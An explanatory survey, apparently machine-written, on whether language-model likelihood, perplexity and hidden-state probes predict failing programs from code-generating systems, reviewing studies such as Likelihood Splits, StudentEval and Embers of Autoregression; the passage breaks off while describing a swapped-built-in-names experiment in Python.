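# Using language-model likelihood to find failures in code-generating AI systems

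## What likelihood measures, and what counts as a failure

A code-generating system is an AI system that turns a request into a program, a database query or the continuation of a half-written file. Its core is a language model, which assigns a probability to every piece of text. Some of the programs fail, and finding them takes effort because somebody has to write tests, run them and read the results. Getting the probability takes almost no extra computation, since the model already calculates it while writing. If low probability predicts failure, testers can check the improbable cases first and find more faults in the same time.

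### Likelihood, perplexity and entropy

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In its example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for", "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, the model picks a word at random in proportion to its probability, adds it to the text, and computes new probabilities for the next word. Real models predict tokens, each of which may be a word, a piece of a word, a bracket or a run of spaces.

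The likelihood of a whole text is the product of its token probabilities, each one computed from everything that stands before it. A product of many numbers below one soon becomes too small for a computer to store, so practitioners add logarithms instead. For a text of $N$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$, the log-likelihood is

$$\log P(t_1,\dots,t_N)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i\mid t_{<i})$$

where $t_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before the $i$-th. The value is zero when every token had probability 1, and it falls further below zero as the text becomes less likely.

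Perplexity turns the same numbers into an average per token:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i\mid t_{<i})\right)$$

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, explain perplexity with a toy language of three colour words. If all three are equally likely at every position, the perplexity is 3. If the model gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, the text "red red red red blue" has a perplexity of 1.89, as though the model were choosing from fewer than two equally likely words. Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues (2025), in *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful*, describe the two extremes. Perplexity is 1 when the model gave every token in the text a probability of 1, and it equals the vocabulary size when the model spreads its probability evenly across its whole vocabulary.

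Entropy describes the whole set of probabilities at one position, before anything fills that position:

$$H_i=-\sum_{v}p(v\mid t_{<i})\log p(v\mid t_{<i})$$

Here $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary. For the four continuations of "So long and thanks for", the entropy is 1.21, the same spread as a choice among about 3.4 equally likely words. The entropy is the same whichever word follows, while the negative log-probability of that word is 0.82 if it is "all" and 2.53 if it is "that". Papers use these terms loosely. For example, *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) describes perplexity as the exponential of average "entropy", meaning the average negative log-probability of the tokens that occurred.

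### Total or average

Total likelihood and perplexity can rank texts differently, so the "least likely" text that a tester starts with can depend on which score she uses. For example, a text of ten tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a log-likelihood of −2.23 and a perplexity of 1.25. A text of forty tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a log-likelihood of −4.21 and a perplexity of 1.11. The longer text's total likelihood is lower by a factor of about seven, but its lower perplexity means it is more predictable per token.

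The total log-likelihood measures how likely an exact text is, so it is low for nearly any long text. The average measures how predictable the text is from one token to the next. In *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*, Godbole and Jia (2022) wanted to collect the rarest examples in existing datasets. Ranking by total log-likelihood favoured long sentences, while ranking by perplexity, which is based on the average, favoured short ones too strongly. To control for length, they grouped examples of similar length and took the least likely from each group. The average has worked better in code generation. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) had Codex, an early OpenAI code model, write many programs for each task, then selected one. Selecting the program with the highest average log-probability beat a random pick,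 while selecting the one with the highest total could be slightly worse than random.

Averages can hide a single improbable token, which matters for code because one wrong token can break a program. A text with 99 tokens at probability 0.99 and one at 0.01 has a perplexity of 1.06, which is lower than the 1.11 of a text whose tokens all have probability 0.9.

A perplexity score also depends on the model and on how perplexity is computed. Chen and colleagues added special tokens for runs of spaces, which reduced the number of tokens needed to represent code by about 30%. Changing the token count changes the per-token average from which perplexity is calculated. Jurafsky and Martin therefore treat two models' perplexities as comparable only if the models share a vocabulary. Kotti and colleagues scored 2,254 source files with 18 open models. To compare results across models, they ranked programming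 languages within each model and compared the ranks. They also had to decide how much preceding text to give each token, because tokens with little context are harder to predict. They moved a 2,048-token window along each file in steps of 512 tokens and left the opening tokens unscored.

### Which text, and which model

Suppose someone asks for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and the system writes a function called `median` whose only working line is `return sorted(xs)[len(xs) // 2]`. We could score at least four different pieces of text here.

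| Text scored | In the example | When the score is available |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | the request for a median function | before the system writes anything |
| The whole generated program | the complete function | once the program is finished |
| A line or token in it | the index `len(xs) // 2` | as the system writes it |
| An input to the finished program | the list `[4, 1, 3, 2]` | when someone runs or tests the program |

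These scores can disagree, and they relate to different faults. A prompt score may reflect a request that is difficult, ambiguous or incomplete. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026) observe in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* that a prompt score cannot detect a mistake in the program, because the program does not exist yet. A generated program's score is normally its probability given the prompt, so an odd program can still score well if the prompt asked for something odd. For an input score, a language model outside the program has to judge how unusual the list is, because the finished function is ordinary software with no probabilities in it.

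The scoring model, which supplies the likelihood, may be the system under test or a separate model. Rathnasuriya and Yang used the system's own probabilities, which describe how certain that system was. Companies that sell access to a model over the internet may not supply these probabilities, which is one reason they studied open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, the usual measure of its size). Godbole and Jia used a separate model, GPT-2, to score questions that other systems then answered. A separate model can be used even when the probabilities of the system under test are unavailable. However, it measures how usual the text is relative to its own training data, and text that was rare there may have been common in the training data of the system under test.

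The scoring model should not have been trained on the text it scores, because that inflates the probability it assigns to the text. When Godbole and Jia adapted GPT-2 to a dataset, they split the data into three parts, trained on two and scored the third, then rotated until every part had been scored. Kotti and colleagues used only files from projects under GNU licences, because the documented training data for LLaMA and StarCoder 2, two of the model families in the study, excludes such code. They could not confirm the same for the other models.

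### Failure means failing the tests

Chen and colleagues judged generated programs by running them. Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written Python tasks with an average of 7.7 tests each. A program counts as correct if it passes all the tests for its task, and as a failure otherwise. They decided against comparing programs with a reference solution because a task has a vast number of correct solutions that look nothing alike. When they tested BLEU, a standard measure of overlap between texts, programs that behaved differently from the reference often scored higher than programs that behaved the same. Some datasets of database queries still use a reference answer. Godbole and Jia scored generated queries by exact match, allowing for harmless reordering, so a correct query in an unexpected form can count as a failure.

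The usual summary measure is pass@1, the share of tasks that a system solves with a single generated program. An experimenter can estimate it with less noise by generating $n$ programs for each task, counting the $c$ that pass, and averaging $c/n$ over all tasks. Pass@1 depends heavily on the tasks. Rathnasuriya and Yang measured a pass@1 of 78.0% for OpenCoder-8B-Instruct on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, and 23.8% for the same model on BigCodeBench, whose tasks rely more on software libraries.

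Whether a program passes also depends on which tests it is given. The median function above correctly returns 2 for `[3, 1, 2]`, but it returns 3 for `[4, 1, 3, 2]`, where the median is 2.5. If every test uses a list of odd length, the function passes. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), which introduced HumanEval+, reported that its stronger tests cut pass@1 by up to 19.3%. Some programs that experiments label "correct" are therefore faulty, and a score that flagged them would not be counted as finding a failure.

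### Measuring whether a score finds failures

When each program has a score and a pass or fail result, the standard way to compare the two is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which many papers shorten to AUC. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failing program is scored as riskier than a randomly chosen passing one, with ties counting half. Here is a made-up example with perplexity as the risk score.

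| Program | Perplexity | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.40 | fail |
| B | 1.25 | pass |
| C | 1.15 | fail |
| D | 1.10 | pass |
| E | 1.05 | pass |

Two programs fail (A and C) and three pass (B, D and E), which gives six pairs of one failing and one passing program. A has a higher perplexity than B, D and E. C has a higher perplexity than D and E but a lower one than B. The failing program therefore has the higher perplexity in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that failing programs tend to have lower perplexity than passing ones.

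AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on how common failures are. It is therefore a fair way to compare scores across systems with different pass rates, but a high value can still mean a lot of wasted checking. In the table, a tester with time for two programs would pick A and B and find one failure and one false alarm. If only one program in a hundred failed, an AUROC of 0.83 would mean that about 17 of the 99 passing programs ranked ahead of it.

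### Why rare text might mark weak spots, and why it might not

The hypothesis is based on how language models learn. Training repeatedly adjusts a model to raise the probability of its training text, so patterns that appear more often get more adjustments. Rare patterns should therefore receive low probability, and the model should also handle them badly. Code seems a promising place to test this because, as *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) notes, programmers repeat idioms, which makes code even more regular than ordinary language. Departures from those idioms should stand out. Earlier software engineering research also gives some support, since Ray and colleagues found in 2016 that human-written code containing bugs was less predictable to a language model than correct code.

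Measurements on code give only moderate support to the first half of the argument, that rare patterns get low probability. Cooper and Scholak (2024), in *Perplexed*, scored 49,325 Python files token by token with SantaCoder, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Rarer tokens tended to be harder to predict, with a rank correlation of about −0.32 between a token's frequency and its average negative log-probability. They counted frequency in the files they were scoring rather than in the training data, and they warn that the link may not be causal. The best-predicted token, "usiness", occurred only once, and was presumably easy to predict because it followed a "b" or "B". Across programming languages, Kotti and colleagues found no significant relation between a language's share of LLaMA's training projects and its perplexity. JavaScript had the largest share and a middling perplexity. With only 14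 languages, the study could easily have missed a real effect, but frequency is clearly not the only thing that makes code predictable.

A language model assigns probability to a program's text, but correctness depends on what the program does when it runs. A program can therefore be unlikely but correct, or likely but wrong. Renaming `xs` in the median function to `zebra_crossings` makes the text much less likely without changing what the function does. The original function is short and idiomatic, but wrong for half of all list lengths. Rathnasuriya and Yang give an example from CodeLlama, a code model from Meta, in which two solutions to the same task received similar average token probabilities. One compared every pair of elements, as the task required, and the other compared only neighbouring elements.

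*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that a confident model must have blind spots of this kind, at least for the simple task of copying a string of zeros and ones. The proof covers a broad class of Transformers, the neural-network design behind most current language models. Suppose such a model confidently copies strings of zeros of any length, and the last zero is then changed to a one. As the string gets longer, the changed digit has less effect on the model's output probabilities, until the model wrongly writes a zero in place of the one. Yet the perplexity of the correct copy stays close to its minimum, because perplexity averages over all the digits and the model predicts every other digit easily. The paper reports the predicted pattern in a small Transformer trained for the purpose and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma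 3 4B. The proof establishes that such strings exist for long enough inputs, but not how often similar errors occur in generated code. Measuring that requires running programs and counting the failures.

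## Unlikely prompts

If unlikely prompts led to more failures, a tester could score prompts by likelihood and pick out the risky ones before the system generated any code. The most thorough experiment on this question comes from Godbole and Jia, who in 2022 divided existing datasets by likelihood, trained systems on the likely part and tested them on the unlikely part. They called the result Likelihood Splits. One of the datasets, Spider, pairs English questions about databases with correct queries in SQL, the standard language for retrieving information from a database. Writing the query from the question is a small code-generation task.

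### Dividing a dataset by likelihood

Researchers usually split a dataset at random into examples for training a system and examples for testing it afterwards, so both sets contain common and rare questions. Godbole and Jia instead used GPT-2 medium, a version of OpenAI's 2019 language model, to compute the total log-likelihood of each Spider question. They gave GPT-2 only the English questions, not the SQL. They held out roughly the least likely quarter of the 8,034 examples and trained on the rest. Half of the held-out examples became a development set, for choosing settings and analysing errors, and the other half became the test set.

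They scored the questions in two ways. In the prompted version, they left GPT-2 unchanged, gave it the words "write a database question:" and measured the probability of the question that followed. This score reflects how likely the question is given GPT-2's general training. In the fine-tuned version, they trained GPT-2 further on Spider questions, so the score reflects what is usual within Spider. A question in stock Spider phrasing can therefore move up the ranking. The three-part rotation described earlier kept GPT-2 from scoring questions it had trained on.

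For each version, Godbole and Jia also made a length-controlled split by taking the least likely questions from each length group. They swapped some examples between the training and held-out parts until every basic element of the held-out SQL, such as a function name, occurred at least once in the training part. Without these swaps, a system could fail on a question only because the training part lacked a function it needed.

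### Accuracy on likely and unlikely questions

Godbole and Jia mainly tested T5-base, a 220-million-parameter language model from Google. They trained it separately for each division of the data and counted a query as correct if it matched the reference answer.

| Questions held out for testing | GPT-2 version | T5-base accuracy | With length controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | none | 78.6% | – |
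| Least likely | fine-tuned | 66.0% | 71.3% |
| Least likely | prompted | 60.6% | 73.5% |
| Most likely (reversed split) | fine-tuned | 83.9% | 81.5% |

With fine-tuned scoring, T5-base's error rate rose from 21.4% on the random split to 34.0% on the unlikely questions, a relative increase of 59%. On the reversed split, where T5-base trained on the less likely questions and answered the most likely ones, it did better than on the random split. This suggests that a mismatch between training and test questions is not enough by itself to cause the increase.

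Length explains part of the drop. Controlling for it reduces the drop from 12.6 points to 7.3 with fine-tuned scoring, and from 18.0 points to 5.1 with prompted scoring. A tester might therefore have found much of the same difficulty by counting words, without a language model. T5-base's lowest accuracy on any split of Spider, 50.0%, came from holding out the longest questions.

The choice of scoring model mattered less. When Godbole and Jia replaced GPT-2 medium with GPT-2 large, the two models' scores correlated at 0.96 with fine-tuning and 0.99 with prompting, and the held-out sets differed in 16% and 10% of their examples, respectively. T5-base's accuracy on the fine-tuned split fell further, to 61.8%. This comparison covers only two sizes of the same model, and a model from another family with different training data might rank the questions differently.

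Because Godbole and Jia used GPT-2 to choose the held-out questions, those questions might be hard only for GPT-2. To check, they trained GPT-2 medium, the scoring model, to write the SQL. Its accuracy fell 12.1 points, from 69.3% on the random split to 57.2% on the unlikely questions, slightly less than T5-base's drop of 12.6 points.

The size of the effect varied. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the model ELECTRA-large lost only 2.9 points of accuracy, falling from 85.5% to 82.6%. Godbole and Jia say they cannot guarantee a large drop on a new dataset.

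### What makes unlikely questions harder

The unlikely Spider questions contained more rare words. Godbole and Jia counted a word as rare if it occurs at most once per million words in a frequency list for American English, and found 561 such words in the dataset. They compared the likelihood splits with 500 random splits, and the likelihood splits had higher shares of rare words than chance would produce. Controlling for length brought shorter questions into the held-out set, but a larger fraction of their words were rare. The unlikely questions also had more complex grammar, with more deeply nested phrases, although much of this difference came from their length.

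The unlikely prompts also had harder answers, even though GPT-2 was not given the answers. Spider grades each SQL query by its complexity, such as how many tables it joins and whether it contains a nested query. In the prompted split, 25.4% of the held-out queries were "extra hard", compared with 16.4% in a random split. Low likelihood might therefore be just an indirect way of finding questions that need complicated programs.

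Godbole and Jia tested this explanation on the development sets. They took T5-base's accuracy for each grade on the random split and calculated what its overall accuracy would be if only the mix of grades changed.

| Grade of SQL query | Share of random split | Accuracy | Share of unlikely split | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 22.5% | 92.3% | 7.7% | 81.3% |
| Medium | 40.9% | 82.3% | 43.5% | 71.6% |
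| Hard | 20.1% | 78.4% | 23.3% | 60.1% |
| Extra hard | 16.4% | 62.9% | 25.4% | 52.5% |

T5-base scored 80.6% on the random development set and 64.8% on the unlikely split, a drop of 15.8 points. Weighting the random-split accuracy for each difficulty grade by that grade's share of the unlikely split gives a projected accuracy of 77.15%, so the harder mix of programs accounts for about 3.5 points of the drop. Accuracy was lower in every grade, including the easy one. However, the comparison used the prompted split without length control, so longer questions may explain some of the remaining drop.

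They ran a similar check on SQL structures absent from the system's training data, such as a new combination of familiar functions. At least one new structure occurred in 43.6% of the unlikely examples and 25.5% of the random ones. Projecting accuracy from this difference alone gives 75.9%, again well above the observed accuracy. The two explanations probably overlap, because complex queries have more room for new combinations. Adding their contributions would therefore overstate how much they explain.

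Some unlikely text is also hard for people or has a wrong reference answer. Godbole and Jia could estimate this on the SNLI dataset because five people labeled about 10% of its examples. The task in SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Human accuracy fell from 88.7% on random splits to 83.6% on the unlikely examples of the fine-tuned split. ELECTRA-large's accuracy fell further, from 91.0% to 82.6%. Most of the model's difficulty therefore seems to be real, but people had trouble with some of the same examples.

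Typing errors are one reason for low-likelihood failures. In one SNLI example, martial artists perform in front of a crowd outdoors, and the second sentence reads "There is a crown outdoors." The reference answer is that the second sentence follows from the first, since its writer evidently meant "crowd". RoBERTa-large, another language model in the study, answered that it neither follows nor contradicts, which is right for the sentence as written but counts as a failure because it differs from the reference answer. Spider has no comparable human estimate, so we don't know what share of its low-likelihood failures come from faulty questions or answers.

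### The effect of changing the training data

A Likelihood Split fills the test set with unlikely questions and removes those questions from training. T5-base was trained on only the likelier three quarters of Spider and tested on the rest, so the 12.6-point drop shows that it failed to generalise from common questions to rare ones. A tester, by contrast, usually has a system that was trained on both kinds and wants to know which requests it will get wrong.

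Answering that would require a simpler experiment: training a system on a random split, ranking its test questions by likelihood, and comparing accuracy along the ranking. Godbole and Jia compared whole splits, but their reversed split allows a rough estimate. T5-base scored 83.9% on the most likely quarter of the questions without having trained on them. If the system trained on a random split would have done equally well on that quarter, its overall accuracy of 78.6% means it averaged about 77% on the other three quarters. The gap between the most likely questions and the rest would then be about 7 points, much smaller than the 18 points between the reversed and original splits. This estimate could be too high or too low. Training on long and difficult questions may have raised the reversed score, while the random-split system had the advantage of having seen similar likely questions in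 training.

Even if the original result holds, it would help a tester only modestly. She would find about 34 failures by checking 100 unlikely questions, compared with 21 by checking 100 random ones. The gain would probably be smaller for a system that had also been trained on rare questions.

Current code models also have far more parameters than T5-base and have trained on far more code and text. Researchers would need to test those models to find out whether prompt likelihood predicts their failures.

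### Prompt perplexity in pretrained models

Testing a pretrained model as it stands avoids the confusion with training data. In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) did this with Meta's OPT models (1.3 to 175 billion parameters) and Bloom, an open multilingual model with 176 billion. They hypothesized that a model performs better when an instruction is in familiar language. They used perplexity as a proxy for familiarity because exact wordings were too rare to count. For one task, only 9 of their 108 instructions appeared in OPT's training data.

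The tasks were classifying short texts, translating single words and naming opposites; none involved generating code. For each task, Gonen and colleagues collected about a hundred wordings of the instruction. They had GPT-3 paraphrase handwritten instructions, then translated the results into other languages and back. They combined each wording with 1,000 inputs and averaged the perplexity of the complete prompts.

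OPT 175B sorted news articles by topic correctly 40.9% of the time when the instruction was "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% of the time when it was "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" Instructions with lower perplexity tended to produce higher accuracy on this task, with a rank correlation of −0.81. Across the seven classification tasks, however, the correlation for the same model ranged from −0.81 to +0.23. On film reviews and offensive tweets, instructions with higher perplexity did slightly better.

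Choosing instructions by low perplexity gave small average gains and some large losses. The three wordings with the lowest perplexity beat the handwritten ones by an average of 1.8 percentage points with OPT and 2.3 with Bloom, but they were 12.5 points worse with Bloom on the news task. About seven of the ten wordings with the lowest perplexity were the same for both models, but only about three of the ten most accurate were.

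Quotation marks accounted for part of the correlation in word translation. Instructions that put the words in quotation marks had lower perplexity and performed better. Among these instructions, the correlation for OPT 175B was weaker, between −0.28 and −0.38 for most languages. Quotation marks may help by marking where the answer begins and ends, rather than by making the prompt more familiar.

Even a strong correlation here would not let a tester predict which requests will fail. Gonen and colleagues compared different wordings of one instruction and averaged over the inputs, which removes differences between individual cases. A tester has many different requests, and some are harder than others for reasons unrelated to wording. A clumsily worded request to add two numbers may have higher perplexity than a fluent request for a difficult scheduling algorithm, yet the model may get only the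 first one right.

In the direct test on code, published in October 2026, Rathnasuriya and Yang compared six prompt-side scores on four open code models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that most performed close to chance. The prompt's average negative log-likelihood, which ranks prompts exactly as perplexity does, had an AUROC of 0.44 to 0.61.

### When surprising content helps

Prompts for code often include a few examples of what the function should return. In *Does Few-Shot Learning Help LLM Performance in Code Synthesis?*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2024) chose the examples that made the prompt most surprising. For each HumanEval+ task, they computed the perplexity of the description together with each example from a large pool, then put the highest-scoring examples in the prompt. The description was the same every time, so differences in the score came from the example. For the 7-billion-parameter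 version of CodeLlama, they reported an average improvement in pass@1 of 5.7%, with an uncertainty of about ±2.2.

They reasoned that an example the model can already predict adds little information. A separate comparison illustrates this by measuring how much each example raised the model's probability of writing the reference solution. For a function that finds prime factors, one of the most useful examples was `factorize(1000) == [2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5]`, and the least useful was `factorize(83) == [83]`. Because 83 is prime, the second example would also fit a function that just puts its input in a list.

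Xu and colleagues use the perplexity of the reference solution as a finer-grained substitute for pass@1, and lower values should mean better performance. Yet they report a higher average for cases that passed (0.64) than for cases that failed (0.21), and perplexity as they define it cannot be below 1. They measured the improvement in pass@1 by running the generated programs, so that result does not depend on this substitute, but it covers only one model and one benchmark.

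The result need not contradict that of Gonen and colleagues, who changed the wording of prompts but kept the meaning. Xu and colleagues changed the information in the prompt. A phrase can have high perplexity because it is awkward, which may confuse the model, or because it states something the model could not have guessed, which may be exactly what the model needs.

### Students' prompts

Beginners are a natural source of awkward prompts. To build the StudentEval dataset, Babe, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) recruited 80 students who had taken one semester of Python. Each student saw a function's name, its parameters and some tests, then described the function in English, and OpenAI's Codex tried to write it. Students could revise a description that failed. The dataset has 1,749 prompts for 48 problems, and Codex could solve every problem from an expert's description.

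Babe and colleagues then gave the prompts to five other models and generated 200 programs per prompt. The 15.5-billion-parameter StarCoderBase had a pass@1 of 65.3% on first-attempt prompts that had worked with Codex and 7.8% on those that had not. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo had 44.8% and 10.9%. Something about the prompts therefore affected several models in the same way. The study did not measure how likely the prompts were, so its results do not show whether unusual language was the cause.

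Some of its findings suggest other causes. One problem requires a function that turns a list of numbers into capital letters, with −1 marking the start of a new string. One description of it, "Create a ABC list with the capital letters in the alphabet", is in poor English but contains the necessary detail, and has a pass@1 of 80%. Another, with a pass@1 of zero, doesn't mention capitals, which the tests require. Likelihood does not directly measure whether a detail is missing. "Write a function that returns the middle value of a list" is ordinary English, but it doesn't specify what to do when the list has an even number of items.

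Babe and colleagues also looked for words that affected StarCoderBase's pass rate, allowing for differences between problems. Prompts containing "return" did better. The researchers' explanation is that students who wrote "output" left it unclear whether the function should return a value or print it. Prompts containing "list" also did better, while those containing "array" did slightly worse, although the effect of "array" narrowly missed statistical significance. "List" is the standard Python term, so these results fit the idea that models do better with familiar language. Testing that idea would require measuring the prompts' likelihood under the model.

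Longer prompts passed more often in StudentEval, the opposite of the result for long questions in Spider. The pattern came mainly from students' last attempts, because students tended to add detail when they revised. Added detail lowers a prompt's total likelihood, so ranking these prompts by total likelihood could mark the better ones as riskier.

A single run can also be misleading about a prompt's quality. With the smaller models, nearly 10% of the prompts that had succeeded for a student passed less than 20% of the time. One prompt that is clear to a person led StarCoderBase to write at least seven functions that behaved differently. An experiment that generates only one program per prompt will label some bad prompts as good, which makes any prompt score look less accurate than it is.

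### Rewording the same request

Other researchers systematically vary the prompt for a single task. Their results show how much wording can matter, but not whether less likely wording is worse. *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation* (2024) compared combinations of common prompting techniques, such as giving the model a role or asking it to reason step by step. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best and worst combinations differed by about 10 percentage points in pass@1. The worst, step-by-step reasoning alone, scored 47.1%. Most techniques had no statistically significant effect on correctness.

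Pass@1 normally reflects one wording per task. *Benchmarking and Revisiting Code Generation Assessment* (2025) criticises this practice because generating more programs from the same prompt cannot show how a model would handle another wording. The study instead tests models on altered versions of each prompt.

*More Than a Score* (2025) starts with a very detailed prompt on which the model has a pass@1 of at least 80%, then removes detail in steps to test whether more detail ever makes the model worse. This design could help interpret prompt likelihood, because a prompt's likelihood changes with its level of detail. If shortening a prompt raises its total likelihood but lowers its pass rate, missing information explains the failures better than unfamiliar language does.

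Very small changes to a prompt can affect the security of the generated code as well as its correctness. *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) made minimal edits to prompts for three open code models with 30 to 70 billion parameters. In the main experiments, each model always chose its most probable next token. This removes the randomness of ordinary generation, so a difference between two programs can be traced to the edit. Measuring the likelihood of the original and edited prompts would be a simple addition, and would show whether the edits that cause failures also lower likelihood.

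StudentEval contains a naturally occurring edit of this size. Some students wrote "aspen" where the tests expected "Aspen", and the resulting programs failed, presumably because the model copied the spelling in the prompt. A language model might well assign the lower-case form a lower probability, but the programs failed because the instruction was wrong, and a fluent prompt with the wrong name would have failed too.

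### Predicting failure from the model's internal state

A model computes much more from a prompt than its probability. At every token it produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers from which it derives the probabilities for the next token. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the program will pass before the model has written any of it.

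Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, tried this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, an open model with about 4 billion parameters. The 444 tasks came from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competition-style programming problems. On tasks held back from training, the probe had an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, so the probe might have succeeded partly by picking up on prompt length. After Di Cicco removed the linear effect of prompt length from every number in the hidden state, the probe still reached 0.842.

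*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) also trained probes on hidden states from before generation, using mathematics problems and LiveCodeBench. The goal was to predict how often a model would solve a problem over repeated attempts, so that a system could send each request to the model most likely to answer correctly. The study of minimal prompt edits likewise trained probes to predict whether a program would work and whether it would also be secure.

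These probes do not measure likelihood, and they take more work to set up. Computing a prompt's likelihood requires no labelled examples, while a probe needs a set of tasks that the same model has already passed or failed, as well as access to the model's hidden states.

Another option is to wait until the model has written its first few tokens. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026) altered prompts for code models and measured how uncertain the models were at the start of their answers. Most of the individual uncertainty scores had no statistically significant correlation with whether the final program failed. A simple statistical model combining several of them predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.69. Because the scores describe the output, this study also did not test whether the prompt's likelihood predicts failure.

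Di Cicco's result suggests that failures can be predicted before the model writes any code, and that unpredictability is therefore not why prompt perplexity performs poorly. At least for Qwen3-4B, information about the coming failure was already present when the model finished reading the prompt. Perplexity measures how well the model predicted the words of the request, not whether it can solve the problem they describe. The AUROC of 0.881 comes from a different model and benchmark than the 0.44 to 0.61 for prompt likelihood, so the gap between them does not fairly measure how much better probes are.

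## Tasks whose correct answer is unlikely

Suppose the request for a median function also says, "In this language, the first item in a list is number 1." The request is still ordinary English, so a prompt score is unlikely to flag it. But for a list of odd length, the correct index is now `len(xs) // 2 + 1`, while almost every Python program in a model's training data would use `len(xs) // 2`. If the model writes the usual line, its function will return 1 instead of 2 as the median of `[3, 1, 2]`.

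Some tasks have an ordinary question but an improbable correct answer, and the risk is that the model writes something more familiar instead. This differs from the problem of unlikely prompts, which Godbole and Jia's Likelihood Splits studied by ranking questions without looking at the answers.

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argues that training on next-word prediction should make a model's accuracy depend on probability, even when a task has only one right answer. Its experiments, the best known on this question, tested June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks that did not involve code, such as reversing a list of words and decoding simple ciphers.

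### Likely and unlikely answers

Their argument starts from Bayes' rule. If $x$ is the input and $y$ is a possible answer, then

$$P(y\mid x)\propto P(x\mid y)\,P(y)$$

Here $P(x\mid y)$ measures how well the answer fits the input, and $P(y)$ is how probable the answer is as a piece of text, whatever the input. Only one sentence fits a given coded message, so $P(y)$ should make no difference. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly gives some weight to several answers, and the more familiar ones then have an advantage because their $P(y)$ is higher. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that a model carries out this calculation.

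One coded sentence ended with "a bridge of their owl", but GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own", which a reader would expect there. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model's decoding of the letters favours "owl" by nine to one, but "own" is a hundred times more common after those words. Combining the two favours "own" by about eleven to one.

To vary the probability of the answer, the researchers took 100 sentences from GlobalVoices, an online news service. They used a language model to replace some words with improbable ones of the same length that fitted the grammar. For the least likely set, they shuffled the words of these altered sentences. GPT-4 was much less accurate on the least likely set than on the most likely one.

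| Task | Likely answers | Unlikely answers |
|---|---|---|
| Put a reversed list of words back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Decode a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places | 51% | 13% |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |

In the cipher task, the coded messages were about equally improbable in every set, so input probability does not explain the drop. The word-swapping result is harder to interpret because the inputs became less likely along with the answers.

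The wrong answers also fit the theory. When the researchers changed a single word in each likely sentence, as with "owl", both models wrote the expected word more often than the correct one. With a rarer cipher, GPT-4's answers sometimes had almost nothing to do with the message. For example, it decoded a sentence about a doctor of humanities as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

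### Rare tasks and rare inputs

McCoy and colleagues also compared common and rare versions of the same task, using a large collection of web text to estimate how common each one was. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages when each letter was shifted by one place, 76% when the shift was three (the one Julius Caesar used), and 2% when it was two. A shift of two is no harder than a shift of three, but people rarely use it.

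GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order with 80% accuracy and into reverse alphabetical order with 32%. The web text mentioned alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. For numbers, ascending and descending order are both common, and GPT-4's accuracy was similar, at 82% and 80%.

The probability of the input mattered much less than the probability of the output. When GPT-4 encoded sentences instead of decoding them, its accuracy was 21% for likely sentences and 11% for unlikely ones. Input probability had no statistically significant effect on how well GPT-4 reversed words, wrote Pig Latin or formed acronyms.

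The researchers had predicted this difference. A model that is uncertain about the answer is more likely to give a familiar one, and models are nearly always somewhat uncertain. A rare input should cause trouble mainly when the task requires knowledge of that particular input. For example, GPT-4 gave the correct birthday for 99% of the most frequently mentioned public figures and 23% of the least mentioned.

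Encoding and decoding are the same operation in the 13-place cipher, because shifting a letter by 13 twice brings back the original. Yet GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when decoding text into a likely English sentence, and 21% of the time when encoding such a sentence. If accuracy in programming also depends on how likely the correct answer is, that may partly explain why prompt likelihood predicts failures so poorly.

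### Swapped names in Python

Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, tested the idea on code. Python has built-in functions such as `len`, which gives the length of a list, and `print`, which displays text. A program can exchange their names with one line:

`len, print = print, len`

After a program swaps the names `print` and `len`, `print(x)` gives the length of `x` and `len(x)` displays `x`. Any later code that uses the names in the ordinary way is wrong.

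The researchers collected 1,000 functions from 559 GitHub projects, each with a written description and using at least two built-in functions. They gave the models a line swapping the names of two of those built-in functions, followed by the start of the collected function and its description. They then compared the likelihoods of two completions: the original code, which the swap had made incorrect, and the same code with the two names exchanged to match.

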